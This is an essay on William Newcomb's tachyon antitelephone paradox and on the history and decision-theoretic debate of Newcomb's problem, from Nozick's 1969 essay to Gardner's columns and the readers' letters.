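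*A Consistent Theory of Tachyons with Interesting Physics for Neutrinos* (2022) treats the tachyon as a spread-out wave instead of a point, and finds that the difference between emitting and absorbing it can fade smoothly. That may be true of a tachyon, but it is hard to see how the authorship of a play could fade in the same way. *A note on a new paradox in superluminal signalling* (2017) sides with Newcomb and his co-authors on this point. It treats the direction of information flow as the same for all observers, and concludes that Tolman's paradox still stands within special relativity.

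Eckstein, Miller and colleagues proved in *The operational no-signalling constraints and their implications* (2025) that in flat spacetime, if people can freely choose what to send, faster-than-light signalling leads either to a logical paradox or to a breach of the principle of relativity. They take the principle to mean that if experimenters can send a signal in one frame, they must be able to send the corresponding signal in every other. Bilaniuk and Sudarshan's preferred frame breaches the principle in this form. The proof also counts against a 2022 claim that people could detect causal loops in flat spacetime without paradox. In curved spacetime the result holds only locally.

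Mehta (2025), in *Breaching the light barrier without paradoxes*, agreed that reinterpretation fails for the more complicated exchanges. To avoid the paradox, he replaced each tachyon that goes backward in time with an infinite shower of tachyons that go forward. The momenta in the shower add up to infinity, so he used a mathematical technique called zeta-function regularisation to give them the finite total he needed. His transmitters must also be made of matter with negative mass, which nobody has found.

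Interest in the subject had revived in 2020, when Andrzej Dragan and Artur Ekert proposed that observers, too, might move faster than light, and that this could explain why quantum events are random. Sen, Salzger and Vilasini (2026), in *Causal Trade-Offs in Superluminal Extensions of Relativity*, tested the proposal on a simple message. Alice sends one bit by opening a shielded particle source or leaving it shut, and Bob looks for a particle. They proved that the following cannot all be true:

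- Alice's bit and Bob's result are correlated.
- Some change of frame destroys the time order of the two.
- Nobody can signal faster than light.
- All frames agree on the probabilities.
- Alice's bit is a free choice in every frame.

Randomness in where events happen could make the proposal work only if it were enormous. For a message that takes one second, the position of Bob's result would have to be uncertain by about 300,000 kilometres. The proposal could also be defended by saying that Bob is the sender in some frames. Sen and colleagues asked what it would then mean to call the bit Alice's choice, a question very similar to the one about *Hamlet*. They also found that swapping the roles doesn't always restore the right order.

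### Benford's account, and Newcomb's problem

Benford remembered the collaboration as quick and rather amusing. He and two friends had discussed the reinterpretation principle, and they wrote the paper to refute it. When Newcomb mentioned Simon Newcomb, who had argued that aeroplanes were impossible, Benford wondered whether the three of them would look equally short-sighted one day. He kept thinking about tachyons and in 1980 published *Timescape*, a novel in which scientists use them to send a message to the past. In the book the universe splits whenever a message would cause a paradox, so the senders never live in the world they have changed. Benford said he hadn't taken this idea seriously enough to work it out as physics, and was astonished in 1992 to find David Deutsch proposing something similar in *Physical Review D*.

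The antitelephone and Newcomb's problem both connect a later act with an earlier fact, but in the antitelephone the act causes the fact. The predictor in Newcomb's problem needs only good evidence about the player before the choice, not a signal from the future. The player also can't see into Box 2, and so can't look at the earlier fact and then act against it, as A does at three o'clock. According to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb did not insist that the predictor be perfect, perhaps to avoid time paradoxes. They also wrote that he devised the problem at about the time of the tachyon paper, but in the same article they dated the problem to 1960, and the *Physical Review* received the paper in June 1969. Benford came to Livermore only after finishing his doctorate in 1967, so he wasn't there when Newcomb devised the problem if the 1960 date is right. Benford may have been remembering when he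 and Newcomb talked about both.

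## How Newcomb's problem reached print without a paper by Newcomb

Newcomb had devised the problem by 1963, well before the tachyon paper. Robert Nozick heard it that year from Newcomb's friend Martin Kruskal, of Princeton University's astrophysics department. Nozick explained this at the start of "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", the 1969 essay that first put the problem into print. He also discussed the problem in 1963 with Kruskal, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf and Newcomb himself.

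### From Livermore to Princeton

The usual date for the invention, 1960, rests on later accounts. Wolpert and Benford gave that date fifty years later. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, a French book chapter that draws on Gardner's writings, adds that Newcomb was thinking about the prisoner's dilemma at the time. Gardner talked at length with Newcomb about the problem, so the story may go back to Newcomb himself.

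In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by testifying against the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both testify than if both keep quiet. In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright give the dilemma the same four payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with a cooperating partner in place of a Being who predicts one-boxing. A player receives $1,000,000 if both players cooperate, $1,001,000 for defecting against a partner who cooperates, $1,000 if both defect, and nothing for cooperating alone. If the partner thinks so much like the player that their choices nearly always match, the player has the same reason to cooperate as to take one box. This resemblance makes the story about the prisoner's dilemma plausible but doesn't confirm it.

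Kruskal was one of the four physicists who developed the energy principle that Newcomb used in his 1960 stability test. Newcomb had worked at Project Matterhorn in Princeton, and the two may well have met there. According to a 2002 Slate article written just after Nozick's death, Kruskal passed the problem on to Nozick at a cocktail party, which Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended". Kruskal's first name appears in the article as David, which was his middle name.

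Nozick completed his doctorate at Princeton that year. His dissertation, "The Normative Theory of Individual Choice", proposed a rule for deciding between two principles of choice, and he wrote in a note to the 1969 essay that he had attached "some reservations due to Newcomb's example". The problem had therefore influenced a written work by the end of 1963, although Nozick never published the dissertation in that form.

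Nozick kept thinking about the problem, on and off, for about five years before he published his essay on it in a volume honouring the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. The Dutch publisher Reidel dated the book 1969, but Nozick and Gardner both gave 1970, the date of the Humanities Press edition that Nozick cited. Both dates refer to the same essay.

### What Nozick added

Wolpert and Benford credit Nozick, not Newcomb, with pointing out that two accepted principles conflict in the problem. Under the expected-utility principle, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. Under the dominance principle, a person should choose an action that turns out better than the alternative in every possible state of the world.

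If the Being is equally accurate whichever choice the player makes, one-boxing has the higher expected utility once that accuracy exceeds 0.5005. With a guaranteed prize of K and a possible prize of M, the break-even accuracy is ½ + K/(2M). This is close to one half here because $1,000 is small compared with $1 million. If Box 1 held $900,000, the Being would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time before one-boxing paid better.

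The words "whichever choice" matter because a predictor can be right about most people while being wrong about every two-boxer. About 70 per cent of the readers who wrote to Gardner and chose one of the two actions chose one box. *Slate* pointed out that an ordinary person could be right about 70 per cent of them by always predicting one-boxing. But that predictor would always put the million in Box 2, so two-boxers would collect $1,001,000. *Slate*'s writer would therefore take both boxes against a predictor who relied on such statistics. One-boxing has the higher average payoff only when p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1.001, where p₁ is the chance that the Being is right about a one-boxer and p₂ the chance that it is right about a two-boxer. For someone who always predicts one-boxing, the sum is exactly 1.

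The dominance argument needs no probabilities, but it depends on how one divides up the possibilities:

| | Box 2 full | Box 2 empty | Being right | Being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take only Box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only Box 2, whether Box 2 is full or empty. If the player instead divides the cases by whether the Being's prediction is right or wrong, neither choice is better in both cases, even though the four outcomes are the same.

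One way to settle the matter is to trust dominance only when the probabilities of the states don't depend on the action. Box 2 is much more likely to be full for a player who takes one box than for a player who takes two, so this rule favours expected utility and one-boxing. Nozick had suggested the rule in his dissertation, and Richard Jeffrey did so in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Jeffrey's theory weights each payoff by its probability given the action. *Preface to this edition* (2016), from Cambridge University Press, presents Nozick's essay as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and dominance, although by Nozick's account his dissertation had pointed out the conflict between expected utility and dominance two years before Jeffrey's book.

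Nozick rejected the rule in the 1969 essay, using an example he retold in Gardner's column. A man knows his father is either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and anyone who inherits the gene for it also inherits a tendency towards scholarship. If S is the father, the man has the gene. He must choose between graduate school, which he would somewhat prefer, and professional baseball.

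Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an academic life is worth 10 points more than baseball and that early death subtracts 1,000. Suppose also that S has an 80 per cent chance of being the father if the man becomes an academic and a 20 per cent chance if he plays baseball. Then the academic life averages 10 − 800 = −790 points and baseball averages −200, so under the rule he should play baseball. Nozick called that reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's career can't change who his father was, and he will be happier as an academic either way.

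Nozick concluded that the choice should depend on whether an action influences the state of the world, not on whether it is evidence about that state. The player's choice can't influence what is already in Box 2, so he favoured taking both boxes. Schmidtz and Wright write that Jeffrey's theory had exposed cases in which dominance misleads, and that Nozick found expected utility can mislead in a similar way. They would take both boxes if they knew that the choice had no effect on the contents, but only one box if they couldn't rule out an effect.

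Nozick saw a weakness in his example. A man who would rather be an academic already has evidence of the scholarly tendency, whatever he goes on to do, so choosing baseball should give him no comfort. The example works only if the tendency shows in decisions and not in preferences, and Nozick wasn't sure how to make sense of that. He also thought that finding a similar easy case wasn't enough to settle a hard one, and that one also had to explain why the hard case felt harder. He suggested that Newcomb's problem feels harder partly because the contents of the box depend on a belief about the action the player is considering, and because the player's earlier state helps to explain both the action and the contents.

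Wolpert and Benford argued that there is no real conflict, because the two arguments belong to different games. In the one-boxer's game, the player sets the probability of each choice, and the Being's accuracy fixes the probability of each prediction given that choice. In the two-boxer's game, the Being sets the probability of each prediction, and the player chooses independently of it. Both descriptions can't be true if the Being does better than chance and the player might choose either option, because its predictions are then correlated with the choices. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, many people now think this solves the problem. But Nozick's argument for taking two boxes doesn't require the choice to be independent of the prediction. A two-boxer can agree that the two are correlated, as the son's career and his father's identity are, and still deny that the choice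 affects what is in the box.

### Gardner's columns and the readers' letters

Gardner introduced the problem to a much larger audience in July 1973, in a *Scientific American* column titled "Free will revisited, with a mind-bending prediction paradox by William Newcomb". A second column, "Reflections on Newcomb's problem", followed in March 1974 and included Nozick's comments on the readers' letters. Some reference works mention only the second column and so date the problem's first appearance in the magazine eight months too late. The magazine's own list, *Articles by Martin Gardner Alluded to in “Let the Games Continue”*, gives both dates.

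Nozick had agreed to look through the letters, which ran to more than 650 pages, and he sent Gardner his comments in October 1973. He sorted the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox:

- 89 would take only Box 2.
- 37 would take both boxes.
- 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent.
- 5 recommended some form of cheating.
- 4 said the predictor couldn't exist, because supposing that it did led to a contradiction.

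That is about 2.4 one-boxers for every two-boxer. Creature and Creator's *Newcomb’s Problem* puts the ratio too low, at roughly 3 to 2. A later survey of philosophers, cited on the same page, found about that ratio in the other direction, with 292 choosing two boxes and 198 choosing one. Neither group represents people in general, and the letters came only from readers who cared enough to write. Nozick's friends and students had divided almost evenly, with many on each side thinking the other was being silly.

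Many one-boxers treated the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the Being, which would predict this and leave Box 2 empty. Nozick replied that this misread the two-boxers, who expect to get $1,000 and still think taking both boxes is right, because by then the contents can't change. Some two-boxers wrote that they were sorry to see rational people do worse than irrational ones, but they kept to their choice.

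Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, disputed the premise that the million is either in the box or not. He wrote that in quantum mechanics it may be false to say that an electron went through one slit or the other, and that perhaps the box has no definite contents until somebody opens it. Nozick asked what difference it would make if the far side of Box 2 were transparent and someone had been looking into it for a week. He thought the decision would be the same, although the observer would already know whether the money was there.

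The economist William Bamberger was one of the few two-boxers who tried to explain the one-boxers' mistake. He wrote that they were comparing the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when the question is what a single person would gain by choosing differently. Nozick thought this left open how to work out the probabilities for that person.

Other readers said their choice would depend on when the Being made its prediction. If it had predicted before they heard of the problem, they would take both boxes, since their thinking could no longer affect the prediction. If it predicted after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to settle on one box. Some of them hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both, but Nozick remarked that they gave the Being too little credit.

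Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, would take both boxes as a gesture in favour of free will. If Box 2 was empty, he would at least have shown his defiance by giving up a million dollars, and if it was full, he would have proved the Being fallible. Richard Miles of California proposed that, before choosing, he would sell someone else the contents of whichever box or boxes he took for $10,000.

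Gardner later sided with the smallest group. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, he wrote in 1986 that no being could make predictions that interact causally with the events it predicts. He compared such a being to the village barber who shaves all the men who don't shave themselves, and nobody else. That barber can't exist, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't.

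### Newcomb's own views

Newcomb would have taken one box. Benford recalled that Newcomb explained his choice by asking, "why fight a God-like being?" Benford published this recollection more than ten years after Newcomb's death, but it has some support. *Slate* called Newcomb a one-boxer in 2002, without giving a source, and Creature and Creator attributes the same report to Gardner's 1973 column. If that attribution is correct, Gardner printed the report while Newcomb was alive and could have corrected it.

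Benford also recalled that Newcomb didn't insist on a perfect predictor, which agrees with Nozick's version of the problem. Nozick's Being has never made a mistake that the player knows of, but the player is almost, not completely, certain that it will be right this time.

The most detailed of Newcomb's recorded ideas is a variant of the problem, which Nozick described in the 1974 column. Some readers had suggested that if such a Being existed, people might have to accept that a choice can cause an earlier event. Newcomb seems to have thought that the variant made this harder to believe. The Being puts a slip of paper in Box 2 with an expression for a whole number on it, and the player wins the million only if the number is prime. The Being writes a prime, such as 2⁶¹ − 1, if it predicts one-boxing, and a composite number, such as 2⁶⁷ − 1, if it predicts two-boxing. Few players could tell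 by looking which kind of number they had, but whether a number is prime is a matter of arithmetic, and it is hard to see how anyone's choice could determine it.

Nozick answered that a believer in backward causation doesn't have to claim that it could. On that view, the choice affects which number the Being wrote down, and the rest follows from arithmetic. This seems right, and it makes the variant no harder for such a believer than the original problem, in which the choice would affect whether the Being put money in the box. If Nozick reported him correctly, though, Newcomb doubted backward causation and took one box anyway, so his reason was probably not that he thought he could change the past.

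### Why Newcomb didn't publish

Newcomb is not known to have explained why he never published the problem. The closest evidence is Benford's remark that Newcomb invented it "to test his own ideas". He may not have needed a paper for that, since he could test his ideas by talking to friends, but Benford was explaining why Newcomb invented the problem, not why he left it unpublished, and didn't say which ideas Newcomb had in mind. Benford also came to Livermore several years after Nozick had heard the problem, so he can't have seen how Newcomb treated it at first.

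Another possible explanation, though this is inference, is that Newcomb had no obvious place to publish the problem. In the early 1960s he was writing about plasma for physics journals, where a puzzle about boxes of money would have seemed out of place. He was, however, willing to publish short arguments outside his speciality. The antitelephone paper argued from the authorship of *Hamlet*, and he wrote to *Physics Today* about tachyons, although both pieces still concerned physics.

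Newcomb may also have felt that he had nothing to publish except the puzzle. His recorded defence of one-boxing doesn't explain what is wrong with the dominance argument, and the editors of a philosophy journal would have expected him to try. This too is inference, but Nozick had a similar difficulty. Nozick wrote in 1969 that he was not satisfied with his attempts to solve the problem and wasn't sure he was entitled to present the paper. He went ahead because friends who had struggled with the problem encouraged him and he hoped that somebody would solve it and let him stop thinking about it.

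Nozick put Newcomb's name in the title and gave him full credit on the first page, adding, "It is a beautiful problem. I wish it were mine." After that, Newcomb had little need to publish the problem to establish that it was his. Nobody had printed it before 1969, and the most likely explanation is that Newcomb regarded it as something to talk about. Nozick learned of it from a friend of Newcomb's and then discussed it with Newcomb. Benford, who met Newcomb later and in another setting, also knew it as a frequent topic of conversation.
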